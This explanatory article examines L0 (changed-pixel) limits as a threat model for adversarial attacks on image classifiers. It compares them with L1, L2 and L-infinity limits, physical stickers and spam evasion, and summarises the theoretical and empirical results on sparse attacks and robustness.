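# Hamming (L0) distance as a threat model for adversarial attacks, and whether it stands in for physical stickers and patches

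## What a limit on changed pixels means, and what it is said to represent

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Richard Hamming introduced it in 1950, and machine learning research usually calls it L0 distance. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers use it to limit how many pixels an attacker may change, while allowing each of those pixels to change by any amount. Papers that adopt this limit often justify it by pointing to stickers on road signs or dirt on a windshield, which also affect only a small part of the view. This comparison alone does not establish whether robustness to a few changed pixels is evidence of robustness to a real sticker.

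### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, or 1,024 pixels in total. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers and returns a score for every class. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, trained a ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer neural network, on these photographs in the ordinary way. It labelled 93.9% of the test photographs correctly.

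An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, and the perturbation is the difference between that input and the original. Whether such an input shows a real weakness depends on what the attacker had to do to get it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, as part of any defence. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular label. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates white-box from black-box attacks according to the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole model and can use its gradients, which measure how fast the model's scores change as each input number changes. A black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. A limit on changed pixels is a limit on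 capabilities. Some limit on capabilities is necessary because an attacker without one could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a ship, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack has tried to change the answer. With a budget of k = 20 pixels, about 2% of the picture, the ordinary ResNet-18 fell from 93.9% to 0.0%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that even smaller budgets left a close relative of that network with little accuracy, 6.0% at five pixels and 0.1% at ten. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. An older attack that Zhong and Liu also ran at twenty pixels left the same ResNet-18 with 17.5%, which on its own would make the network look more robust than it is. A measured robust accuracy is therefore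 an upper bound on the accuracy that would remain under the best possible attack.

### Counting pixels and counting channels

Write x for the original image and y for the altered one, each with d pixels. In a grey image every pixel is a single number, and Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, define the L0 distance as

L0(x, y) = Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ≠ xᵢ]

where the sum runs over the pixels i = 1, …, d, and the term 1[…] equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they agree. In a colour image pixel i has three channels j, and the pixel counts once if any of the three has changed:

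L0(x, y) = Σᵢ maxⱼ 1[yᵢⱼ ≠ xᵢⱼ]

A pixel budget of k allows any image y that differs from the original image x in at most k pixels and contains only valid colour values. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of these images the pixel-wise L0 ball around x.

Some papers count changed channel values instead of changed pixels, so changing all three channels of one RGB pixel counts as three changes toward the limit.

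| Pixel | Original (red, green, blue) | Altered (red, green, blue) | Channels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.0, 1.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 |

An attacker who changes two pixels may change four channels. The channel count is at least the pixel count and at most three times as large, so an attacker with a budget of 20 pixels may change up to 60 channel values, while one with a budget of 20 channels may change only 20. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, warn that the two threat models are "not directly comparable", and their measurements support this. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 attacks, using a budget of k = 24. Its robust accuracy was 19.0% when k counted pixels and 61.7% when k counted channels. Readers therefore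 need to know whether an L0 result counts pixels or channels before comparing it with another result.

The other common distances measure how much the numbers change. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. For the altered image in the table, these distances are 2.1, 1.1 and 0.8. If the attacker had instead added 0.03 to all twelve numbers, a faint brightening that few people would notice, the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances would drop to 0.36, about 0.10 and 0.03, but the number of changed pixels would rise from two to all four. The brightening is therefore the larger change under L0, even though it is much the smaller under the other three distances.

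Unlike L1, L2 and L-infinity, L0 is not based on a norm, although most papers write "L0 norm". A norm is a measure of length that must double when every entry of a perturbation doubles, but this doubling leaves the number of changed pixels the same. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, presents L0 as a special case of the general formula (Σᵢ |xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), but 1/p is undefined at p = 0. The formula gives the number of changed pixels only if one drops the outer root and lets p shrink towards 0. L0 is still a valid distance between two images, so the loose name does little harm.

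In practice, the failure to scale means that the set of allowed images is not convex. If k = 1, one allowed image might change only pixel 1 and another only pixel 2, but the image halfway between them changes both and exceeds the budget. Under an L2 or L-infinity limit, the halfway image is always allowed. The standard gradient attacks rely on this, which is partly why attacks with a pixel budget need their own methods.

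### From scattered pixels to real stickers

A scattered-pixel attack can change any k pixels in the image. A patch attack has far fewer options because its changed pixels must form one or more connected shapes, such as squares. In a CIFAR-10 image, there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 scattered pixels, but only 812 positions for a 20-pixel rectangle five pixels wide and four high.

Zhong and Liu handle both attacks with one method but measure them differently. They use the plain L0 count for scattered pixels and a group L0 count for patches, which is the smallest number of predefined groups, such as rows, columns or small squares, that together cover every changed pixel. Five separate three-by-three squares therefore have a group L0 count of 5 and a plain L0 count of 45. Papers also differ on whether a patch counts as an L0 attack. *Ti-Patch* (2024), a paper on attacking software that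 scores video quality, calls the adversarial patch the most popular L0 attack. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) say only that their rectangular patch is somewhat similar to L0 attacks, with the added requirement that the changed pixels be contiguous. The term "L0 attack" in an abstract can therefore refer to either scattered pixels or a patch.

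L0 attacks and physically realisable attacks both edit an image file, but a physically realisable attack simulates a change that someone could make to a real object. Wu and colleagues describe their work as "simulating such stickers on digital images" of stop signs. They set aside whether the sticker would survive printing or a change of viewpoint, and concede that this makes their attacker somewhat stronger than a real one. The more recent *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tested plain black or white stickers on Street View images of real street signs, since tampering with the signs themselves may be illegal or dangerous. A classifier gave wrong labels with a confidence as high as 90%.

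In a physical attack, someone alters the object or the camera, and the effect reaches the model through a captured image. The best-known example is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Eykholt et al., 2017), in which researchers put stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from various distances and angles. Stickers resembling graffiti made the classifier give the wrong label the researchers had chosen in 66.67% of the photographs, and stickers resembling abstract art did so in all of them. The classifier made no mistakes on unaltered signs.

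*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reports that the team first ran an L1 attack on digital images of signs to find roughly where stickers would do the most harm, because such attacks tend to concentrate their changes in a few places. They then chose the colours with an L2 attack and printed the result. The finished stickers had to stay within a region on the face of the sign, with no limit on the number of pixels changed.

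The literature does not distinguish between these last two terms. Wu and colleagues use them interchangeably, and NIST lists the stop-sign stickers under "physically realizable attacks". The distinction still matters because printing, lighting, distance and the camera can each make a photographed sticker less effective than a simulated one.

### The published claim and three ways to read it

Croce and Hein state most clearly that a pixel budget represents something physical. They write that, in practice, the L0 attack tests how vulnerable a model is to failed pixels or to "large localized changes on an object e.g. a sticker on a refrigerator", and they give dirt or dust on a windshield as another example. They then object that L0 attacks leave the colour of each pixel unconstrained, which makes the changed pixels easy to see, and they propose a sparse attack that is also hard to notice.

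Similar claims appear across the field. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, suggest that sparse perturbations could correspond to raindrops that reflect the sun on a stop sign, or to scattered flowers that lead a drone to spray pesticide on the wrong part of a field. Zhong and Liu call sparse perturbations "quite common in physical scenarios" and give two examples, broken pixels in LED screens and adversarial stickers on road signs. They treat scattered and grouped changes together, since broken pixels are scattered and a sticker forms a patch. Croce and colleagues say that sparse attacks can be applied in the physical world, but the works they cite for this concern patches and stickers on a camera lens.

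All of these remarks are motivation, made in an introduction or beside a definition. *Ti-Patch* comes closest to giving a reason, which is that L2 and L-infinity attacks spread over the whole image changes that are too small for most cameras to record, while an L0 attack makes large changes that a camera can pick up. This is a fair point about the strength of each change, but it does not establish how big the changed area must be. One pixel of a digital image may correspond to a speck on the sign too small for any camera to resolve from a different distance.

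Three claims of different strength hide in the comparison with stickers:

1. Inclusion: a sticker is one case of a sparse change.
2. Protection: a model that is robust to k scattered pixels is robust to stickers.
3. Ranking: if one model is more robust than another to scattered pixels, it is also more robust to stickers.

A sticker pasted into an image file falls within the L0 ball by definition if it covers no more than k pixels, because the ball contains every arrangement of k changed pixels, clustered or scattered. This applies only loosely to real objects. Two photographs of the same sign seldom agree exactly in many pixels, with or without a sticker, so the literal L0 distance between them is close to the total number of pixels in the image. Dirt near the camera fits the L0 model even less well. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes how a small opaque dot on a lens produces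 a translucent patch in the picture. Each pixel in the patch mixes its original colour with the dot's, and the dot's share is greatest near the centre and fades to almost nothing further out. Dirt on a windshield, if it is similarly out of focus, tints many pixels slightly, and L0 distance counts a faintly tinted pixel the same as a completely replaced one.

Robustness to a limited number of changed pixels guarantees protection against a sticker only if the sticker fits within that limit and the measured robustness is genuine. The first condition is hard to meet. Wu and colleagues tested printed-eyeglass attacks on face recognition in simulation, with frames that covered 6.5% of the image. The same share of a CIFAR-10 photograph is about 67 pixels, more than three times the usual limit of 20. Carlini and colleagues say that robustness under this family of distances does not imply robustness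 under more realistic threat models, but that a network without the first almost certainly lacks the second. By that reasoning, the ordinary ResNet-18's score of 0.0% means it is almost certainly vulnerable to stickers too, though a high score would not show that it could resist them. The inference from a low score is itself open to doubt when the changed pixels can be scattered, since a network might fail only on isolated bright dots that no sticker could reproduce.

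The ranking claim is weaker than the protection claim, but it may be all that someone choosing between models needs. It can hold even if the sticker is far larger than the pixel budget and every model does badly against it, as long as the order of the models stays the same. At twenty pixels, Zhong and Liu measured 61.7% and 36.2% for two models they had trained against scattered-pixel attacks, 16.9% for a model trained against L1 attacks, and 0.0% for the ordinary network. If the ranking claim is right, stickers would leave these four in the same order. Inclusion doesn't support this prediction, because the differences might come from how the models handle isolated dots. Testing it requires running both kinds of attack on the same models.

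## Why attacks that change only a few inputs are studied

Counting changes is a natural way to limit an attacker when each change hurts the attacker equally, however large it is. Email spam comes close to this. A spammer can get an advertisement past a filter by padding it with harmless words, but too much padding spoils the advertisement. Researchers applied this limit to spam more than a decade before the stop-sign stickers of 2017, and others have since applied it to malware, text, tables of records and images, though it fits some of these much better than others.

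### Attackers who pay for each change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who alters messages to get past it. In the simplest version, the filter represents a message as a list of zeros and ones that record whether each word in its vocabulary appears. The spammer can turn zeros into ones by adding words, which costs one unit per word, but cannot delete any, because the original text carries the advertisement. A spam that gets through earns the spammer 20 units, so the spammer gives up on any message that would need more than 20 extra words. The spammer's potential gain therefore sets an L0 limit of 20.

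The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail and adds up the weights. The best way to beat it is to add the most legitimate-looking words first. On a collection of 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages, the filter missed 94 spams before the attack and all 481 after it. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that also estimates how likely it is that a message is a disguised spam. It missed 93 spams, about as many as the ordinary filter missed without an attack. However, they gave it the spammer's exact costs and strategy, which the designer of a real filter would have to guess. They also chose the 20 units as a setting for the experiment, not as an estimate of what spammers earn.

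Two further versions change how the spammer's edits are counted. In the first, each added character counts as a tenth of a unit, so the limit becomes 200 added characters, and the ordinary filter missed 477 spams. In the second, the spammer may only replace words with synonyms, and each replacement counts as one unit. The ordinary filter then missed 408 spams, and the filter built to expect the attack missed 164. Attacks on text often use this second kind of limit, on the number of replaced words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Since one replaced word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, a text attack also needs a rule about which replacements preserve the meaning. Here, the list of synonyms provides that rule.

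In a table of records, such as loan applications, the fields have different prices. An applicant can invent a phone number for nothing but may need forged documents to invent a higher income. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, allow for this by giving each feature its own price aᵢ and charging the attacker

Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|

where xᴬ is the input from which the attacker starts. If every field is a yes or a no and all the prices are equal, this total is proportional to the L0 distance. For a field such as income it behaves like an L1 distance, because a bigger lie costs more. An L0 limit on a table therefore assumes that every field is equally easy to falsify and that the size of the lie makes no difference.

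### Whether a real attacker would accept the limit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most work on defences never identifies an attacker who would have to obey the limits it assumes. They count well over fifty papers, many of which cite security as their motive, that follow what they call the standard rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a randomly chosen test input and may add any perturbation smaller than a fixed limit, measured in L0 or another distance. Gilmer and colleagues ask what product or service faces such an attacker, and whether that attacker would do something easier instead.

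They exempt the spam study by name, noting that it uses an L0 limit "but provides a realistic justification for it". The spammer has a text to preserve, loses something with each added word, and won't accept a total loss greater than the gain. Few image papers offer a similar justification, and no attacker incurs a set loss for each pixel changed.

In place of a single distance, they propose a range of attackers, from the most restricted to the least.

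| What the attacker may submit | Example | What holds the attacker back |
|---|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody could notice | None found | A person who compares it with the original |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector | Viewers must still be able to enjoy the match |
| Any input that looks unsuspicious | A banned person disguising their face from cameras | Guards who watch for odd behaviour |
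| Any input that carries the required content | Spam or malware | The advertisement must persuade, or the program must run |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Only what the attacker can physically make |

A limit on changed inputs does not match any row exactly. Even spam belongs in the fourth row, because a spammer can write a new message from scratch instead of padding an old one. The study by Dalvi and colleagues describes one habit of spammers well but does not cover everything a spammer might do. Gilmer and colleagues accept such work. They praise a 2006 spam filter that resisted deliberate misspellings, because spammers were misspelling words at the time.

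Malware detection is a weaker reason to study these attacks. A statistical malware detector usually works from a list of features taken from the program file, and two of the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues discuss limit how many of those features the attacker may change. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would restrict themselves to a few changes. An author can rewrite the code in many ways without changing what it does, and sophisticated authors already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the routine that decrypts it. One such step may alter a large share of the features with little effort. Gilmer and colleagues allow that an imperfect detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard to alter.

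Gilmer and colleagues apply the same test to road signs. The stickers on the stop sign are far from subtle, and fit the standard rules only if one calls them small in the L0 sense. Designing them also takes more skill and effort than covering the sign with a picture of another sign, putting a bag over it or knocking it down. This objection weakens the claim that pixel budgets describe a likely attacker. It does less to weaken the ranking claim, which does not depend on who puts the stickers there or why. Subtlety can also be worth the extra effort, as Gilmer and colleagues concede, and passers-by are more likely to report a fallen sign than one with graffiti on it.

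Their own experiments illustrate how little an attacker may need. They tested a model that classified MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits stored as grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. The model had withstood many attempts to break it within its L-infinity limit. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle and position, without access to the model's weights or training data. Half the time, they found an error within six tries. A thin line covers a small part of the image and leaves the digit readable, so this is a crude few-pixel attack, though they did not design it around a pixel count.

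### Reasons that do not need an attacker

Input features can go missing even without an attacker. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, start with the example of a face recognition system whose camera loses pixels one by one through hardware or transmission faults. Similarly, words that were common in last year's spam can vanish from this year's, and a patient's record may lack a test that was never run. Since nobody knows in advance which features will go missing, Globerson and Roweis train a linear classifier to withstand the most damaging deletion of up to K features, where deleting a feature means setting its value to zero.

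For a linear classifier, this worst case is easy to find. The score is a sum of terms, one per feature, so the worst case deletes the K features whose terms contribute most to the right answer. In an artificial test with 20 features, one much more informative than the others, an ordinary classifier's error rate rose as that feature was missing more often from the test data, while the robust classifier's error rate stayed roughly constant.

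Counting changed pixels describes dead pixels better than stickers, because dead pixels are scattered, occur one at a time, and matter by their number. But an L0 attacker can choose the most important pixels and set them to any value, while faults occur regardless of a pixel's importance and a pixel stuck at zero has only one possible value. Robustness to the worst-case change of k pixels therefore guarantees robustness to k dead ones, but a model that fails in the worst case may still work well on images from an ageing camera.

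A second reason is to find out which inputs a model depends on. When Globerson and Roweis deleted the 50 most damaging pixels from images of digits, they removed the strokes that separate one digit from another, so a five came to look like a three. They report that features chosen this way are about as useful as those chosen by a standard feature selection method. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) make the same case for neural networks in *σ-zero*, which introduces an attack that searches for the fewest changes that alter the label. On an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack changed a median of five channel values.

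The network may not use those five values to recognise ordinary photographs. An attack that can choose any colour may find places where an extreme value disrupts the network, even though the normal values there hardly matter. In a larger-scale example, Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of MNIST digits, leaving the ink and its surroundings alone, and the model that had withstood L-infinity attacks got every image wrong. Deleting features is a better guide to what a model relies on than free changes are, though free changes are more useful for finding what can break it.

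Gilmer and colleagues also recommend a plainer motive to researchers who have no attacker in mind. A small change to an input should not alter its class, so anyone with a labelled test image can generate many more inputs whose correct labels are known. Errors on these inputs are worth removing whether or not an attacker would exploit them. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) observe in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* that classifying a photograph with a few corrupted pixels is trivial for people but unusually hard for machines.

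### Why one or two changes can be enough

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) give a geometric explanation of this difficulty. They consider targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses a specific wrong label in advance, and they let every input take any real value.

Under that assumption, an attacker can defeat a single linear score by changing one input, whatever the other inputs are. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and decides by the sign of the total. If the total is 5 and some input has a weight of 0.01, lowering that input by a little more than 500 makes the total negative.

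With several scores the attacker has to get all the signs right at once. Each score divides the space of inputs along a hyperplane, the equivalent in many dimensions of a line that divides a page. Together, m hyperplanes divide the space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one list of m plus and minus signs. Twenty hyperplanes can produce 2²⁰ cells, or just over a million, and a classifier may attach any label to any cell. Let M be the table of weights, with one row for each hyperplane and one column for each input, and let b be the list of constants. If the attacker moves from x in direction d by an amount c, the scores become

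M(x + c·d) + b = (Mx + b) + c·Md

As c grows, the last term outweighs the others, and the scores take the same signs as Md. To reach a chosen cell from any starting point, the attacker only needs a direction d that has few non-zero entries and gives Md the right signs.

If d changes one input, Md is a multiple of one column of M. When the signs in the table are random, each column has a one in 2²⁰ chance of matching the list for the target cell. An attacker who can change only one input therefore needs about a million columns, and so about a million input dimensions.

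If d changes two inputs, the attacker can mix two columns in any proportion. As the proportion varies, the signs of the mixture flip one after another, and Shamir and colleagues prove that each pair of columns yields exactly 2m lists of signs, or 40 when m is 20. An input with 250 dimensions has 31,125 pairs of columns, which together yield about 1.2 million lists, slightly more than the number of cells. Changing two inputs instead of one therefore reduces the number of dimensions required from about a million to about 250.

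The figure of 250 is an estimate, because different pairs often yield the same list. In simulations with 250 dimensions, pairs of columns reached about 35% of the cells, whereas fully independent pairs would have reached about 70%. The share rose quickly towards 100% as dimensions were added. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, well above the threshold.

### Steering a neural network with a few inputs

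Many neural networks are piecewise linear. Their units apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, each output is a linear function of the inputs. When a unit switches, the linear function changes. Shamir and colleagues use this property to move a network from one answer to another in small steps. Suppose the network returns a confidence score for each of m classes, and the attacker wants an image x of a seven to receive the same scores as some image y of a three.

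1. Draw a straight line from x to y in the space of inputs, and record the network's scores at every point along it. The scores trace a path made of straight segments, which starts at the scores for x and ends at the scores for y.
2. Choose any m of the inputs and freeze all the others at their values in x.
3. Near the current image, the effect of the m free inputs on the m scores is an m by m matrix. Invert it to find how the free inputs must change for the scores to follow the path.
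4. Move in that direction until a ReLU switches or the path turns a corner. Then compute the new matrix and continue.
5. Stop when the scores equal those of y.

The final image differs from x only at the m free inputs, yet the network gives it the same scores as y. Here m is the number of output scores, because controlling m scores takes m independent inputs.

The procedure needs an extra input because it can get stuck where a ReLU switches. With m free inputs, only one direction of change follows the path. Once the attacker crosses the switching point, the direction given by the new matrix may lead straight back to the side just left, where the old matrix applies again. With m + 1 free inputs, there is a line of suitable changes, and some of them lead onwards. An attack on a network with m classes is therefore predicted to change about m + 1 inputs, regardless of the network's depth or total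 number of inputs.

The argument depends on measuring change by L0 distance. The procedure may take thousands of steps, but they all alter the same m + 1 inputs, so the L0 distance from x never exceeds m + 1. Under L2 distance, thousands of small steps can add up to a large one that soon exceeds the limit. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) takes up the L2 case with a different method, following the network's gradient in very small steps. Two years after the original paper, Shamir and Melamed (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, gave another explanation, this time for changes that are tiny in size rather than limited to a few inputs. They argue that training first pulls the boundary between classes very close to the training images and then pushes shallow dents into it, so that each image ends up just on the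 correct side.

Shamir and colleagues tested their prediction on MNIST, where an image has 784 pixels and m is 10. Their network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and labelled 95.72% of the test images correctly. They ran their randomized procedure 1,000 times, letting it change only the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images. Many runs failed, but the successful ones turned a seven into each of the other nine digits by changing the same 11 pixels in different ways. When the target was a three, all ten scores matched those of the target image to two decimal places. The procedure never succeeded when it could change only ten pixels.

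This agrees closely with the prediction, but the network was very small, and the demonstration shows only one image of a seven. The failure at ten pixels also reflects the procedure more than the network. Matching all ten scores is much stricter than changing the label, so m + 1 changes should be enough, but fewer can also change the label. For an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, the prediction is about 1,001 changes, while Cinà and colleagues typically needed five to get some wrong label.

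### When pixels have a fixed range

A real pixel cannot fall by 500, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A procedure that needs a value outside that range does not produce an image, and Shamir and colleagues say that their analysis does not apply directly to images for this reason. They suggest that changing more pixels by smaller amounts might keep the values in range, but leave the trade-off between the number and size of changes as an open question. They also do not prove that the procedure always reaches the end of its path, since it could take ever shorter steps towards a point partway along. Their argument shows that adversarial examples with few changes probably exist, but an attacker who cannot see the network's weights could not use it to find one.

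The m + 1 inputs can be any inputs, so the argument also applies to stickers. If pixel values were really unlimited, a tiny patch of 11 adjacent pixels would in principle be as dangerous as 11 scattered ones. Any difference between the two must come from what the argument leaves out, above all the limited range of colours and the way trained networks combine neighbouring pixels.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do respect the range. They treat an image as a point in a cube with n dimensions, one for each input value, all between 0 and 1. Take a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The other labels then fill at least half of it, and a known result in high-dimensional geometry establishes that almost every point in the cube lies within a modest number of changes of any region that large. It follows that a random image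 from class c is either misclassified already, or can be given a wrong label by changing at most k values, with probability at least

1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n)

Here U is the maximum of the class's probability density. It equals 1 if the images in the class are spread evenly over the whole cube, and it increases as they become concentrated in a smaller part.

The guarantee becomes strong when k is a few times the square root of n, which is 28 for MNIST (n = 784). With U = 1, the formula guarantees nothing for 23 changed pixels or fewer, and guarantees success on at least 99% of images at 65. Shamir and colleagues need only 11 changed pixels, and their attacker can choose which wrong label the classifier gives, but only because they let pixel values leave the valid range. Shafahi and colleagues keep pixel values in range and cover every possible classifier, neural or not, but guarantee only that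 the attacker can cause some wrong label.

Their weak point is U, because images of digits do not fill the cube evenly. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, and the corners are almost always blank. If a class were spread evenly over one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the cube, the 99% guarantee would require a budget of 430 of the 784 pixels. If every pixel in the class kept to a third of its range, the formula would give no guarantee at any budget. Shafahi and colleagues accept this and conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They illustrate the point by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical ones. This increases n but does not make the task fundamentally easier to attack.

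Shamir and colleagues object to this kind of proof for a related reason. The natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the inputs that receive its label, and they may lie far from the boundary of that region. In that case, a theorem about most points in the region need not hold for photographs.

### Whether adversarial training can remove these examples

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its number of classes, and the network remains piecewise linear. Shamir and colleagues therefore conjecture that adversarial training cannot eliminate adversarial examples that change only a few inputs. They expect the same of any defence that only adds layers or rearranges the network. They exempt filters that make the outputs jump abruptly, such as a median filter, and random noise added to the input, because their argument does not cover these defences.

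Measurements on networks trained against other distances are consistent with this. Cinà and colleagues attacked four CIFAR-10 models trained to resist L1, L2 or L-infinity attacks and succeeded on every test image once the budget was large enough. The median numbers of changed channel values for the four models were 11, 15, 20 and 32 out of 3,072. The prediction for ten classes is 11. Three of the medians are higher, even though any wrong label counted as success, which suggests that the fixed range of colours hinders the attack, as expected.

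Training against L0 attacks themselves is a harder test for the conjecture. The better of Zhong and Liu's two models kept 61.7% robust accuracy when attacks could change twenty pixels, or up to 60 channel values, more than five times the predicted number. The conjecture as stated could still hold, because the attacks had to produce valid colours and may have missed some adversarial examples. But the result undermines a practical conclusion that a reader might draw from the conjecture, that adversarial training is useless against few-pixel attacks. It is also hard to reconcile with Pal and colleagues' statement in the same year that such training seems ineffective against these attacks.

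Theoretical work on simpler classifiers gives a reason to doubt the conjecture in its general form. *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) replaces the usual weighted sum with a truncated one, which discards the k largest and k smallest terms and adds the rest. If the terms are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and k is 1, the ordinary sum is 2.0 and the truncated sum is 1.2. An attacker who changes the 0.6 to −1,000 lowers the ordinary sum to −998.6. The truncated sum falls only to 0.9, because the −1,000 is now the smallest term and is discarded.

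A truncated sum is still piecewise linear and could be built from ReLU units, but the path-following procedure fails on it. Once a changed input becomes extreme enough to drop out, altering it further has no effect, and the matrix in step 3 has no inverse. Shamir and colleagues dismiss this possibility because a random matrix almost always has an inverse, which is fair for a typical network but not for one designed to ignore extreme values. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines truncation with adversarial training and proves that, for two classes of data with bell-shaped distributions, the resulting classifier comes close to the best possible robustness. A piecewise linear classifier is therefore not necessarily vulnerable to a few changes, though this proof covers only a single layer and artificial data.

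Pal and colleagues prove that if some classifier withstands k changes on all but a small share of inputs, then at least one class must have nearly all its images in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−k²/n). This is the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues read in the opposite direction. The condition is weak at the budgets researchers use, since the exponential is about 0.6 for 20 pixels on MNIST. They also prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small regions that lie more than 2k changes apart, with few exceptions. Since people recognise photographs with a few pixels changed, Pal and colleagues argue that natural images must be concentrated in small regions. Their own classifier, which assigns labels using boxes in the input space, provides a proof of robustness for each prediction, but they evaluated it only on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of equally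 small grey images of clothing.

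## How robustness to a few large changes differs from robustness to many small ones

Researchers have trained most published robust image models against L-infinity or L2 attacks, which make small changes to many pixels. On CIFAR-10, these models resist L0 attacks, which make large changes to a few pixels, only somewhat better than an ordinary network does. Much of the reason is that the L-infinity, L2 and L0 limits allow largely different sets of images.

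### The shapes of the limits

A greyscale image with three pixels is a point in a cube, with one axis for each pixel's brightness. Around that point, an L-infinity limit allows a smaller cube, an L2 limit allows a ball, and an L1 limit allows an octahedron whose corners lie on the three lines through the point parallel to the axes. All three shapes are convex, meaning the straight line between any two allowed images stays inside the shape. An L0 limit of one pixel allows only those three lines, cut off where a pixel's brightness reaches 0 or 1. An L0 limit of two pixels allows three flat sheets through the point, each with one pixel unchanged.

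For a colour image, the pieces have more dimensions but fit together in the same way. If an attacker can change up to 20 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph, there is one piece for each possible choice of 20 pixels. Each piece has 60 dimensions, because the attacker controls three channels in each chosen pixel, and all the pieces meet at the original photograph.

The set of allowed images is not convex because there is space between its pieces, and averaging many allowed images can produce one far outside the budget. Suppose 52 attackers start from the same all-black image of 1,024 pixels. Each turns at most 20 pixels white, and each pixel is turned white by exactly one attacker. The average of their images brightens every pixel by 1/52 of the full range, or about 5/255. This is within the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, but it changes 1,004 more pixels than the budget allows. Any convex set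 that contains all the 20-pixel changes must therefore also contain faint changes to the whole image.

### What each limit allows on a CIFAR-10 photograph

Zhong and Liu tested robust CIFAR-10 models trained with typical limits of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The table compares these limits with a budget of 20 pixels. Each figure is the maximum the limit allows when the original pixel values leave enough room for the change.

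| Limit | Pixels changed | L1 distance | L2 distance | Equal change to every channel of 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 20 pixels | 20 | 60 | 7.75 | 1.00 |
| L1, 12 | 1,024 | 12 | 3.46 | 0.20 |
| L2, 0.5 | 1,024 | 27.7 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 1,024 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.03 |

If all 60 channel values in 20 pixels change by the full range of 1, the L2 distance is √60, or about 7.75, more than 15 times the usual L2 limit. Values in mid-grey pixels can change by only 0.5, which halves the distance to 3.87, still far over the limit. By contrast, an L-infinity attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8/255. This changes all 1,024 pixels, but the L2 distance is only 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74.

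So none of these limits contains another. They overlap, since changing 20 pixels by 0.03 each satisfies all four, but a model that withstands every change in the overlap may still fail when a single pixel is fully changed.

The L1, L2 and L-infinity distances bound one another. For a perturbation with d numbers, the L2 distance is between 1 and √d times the L-infinity distance, and the L1 distance is between 1 and √d times the L2 distance. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses these inequalities to extend a theoretical guarantee from L2 attacks to L1 and L-infinity attacks. The guarantee does not extend to L0 attacks, because in the theory a change to even one input can be large enough to cause many errors. Converting from L0 to L2 also fails, because an arbitrarily small L2 change can alter every pixel.

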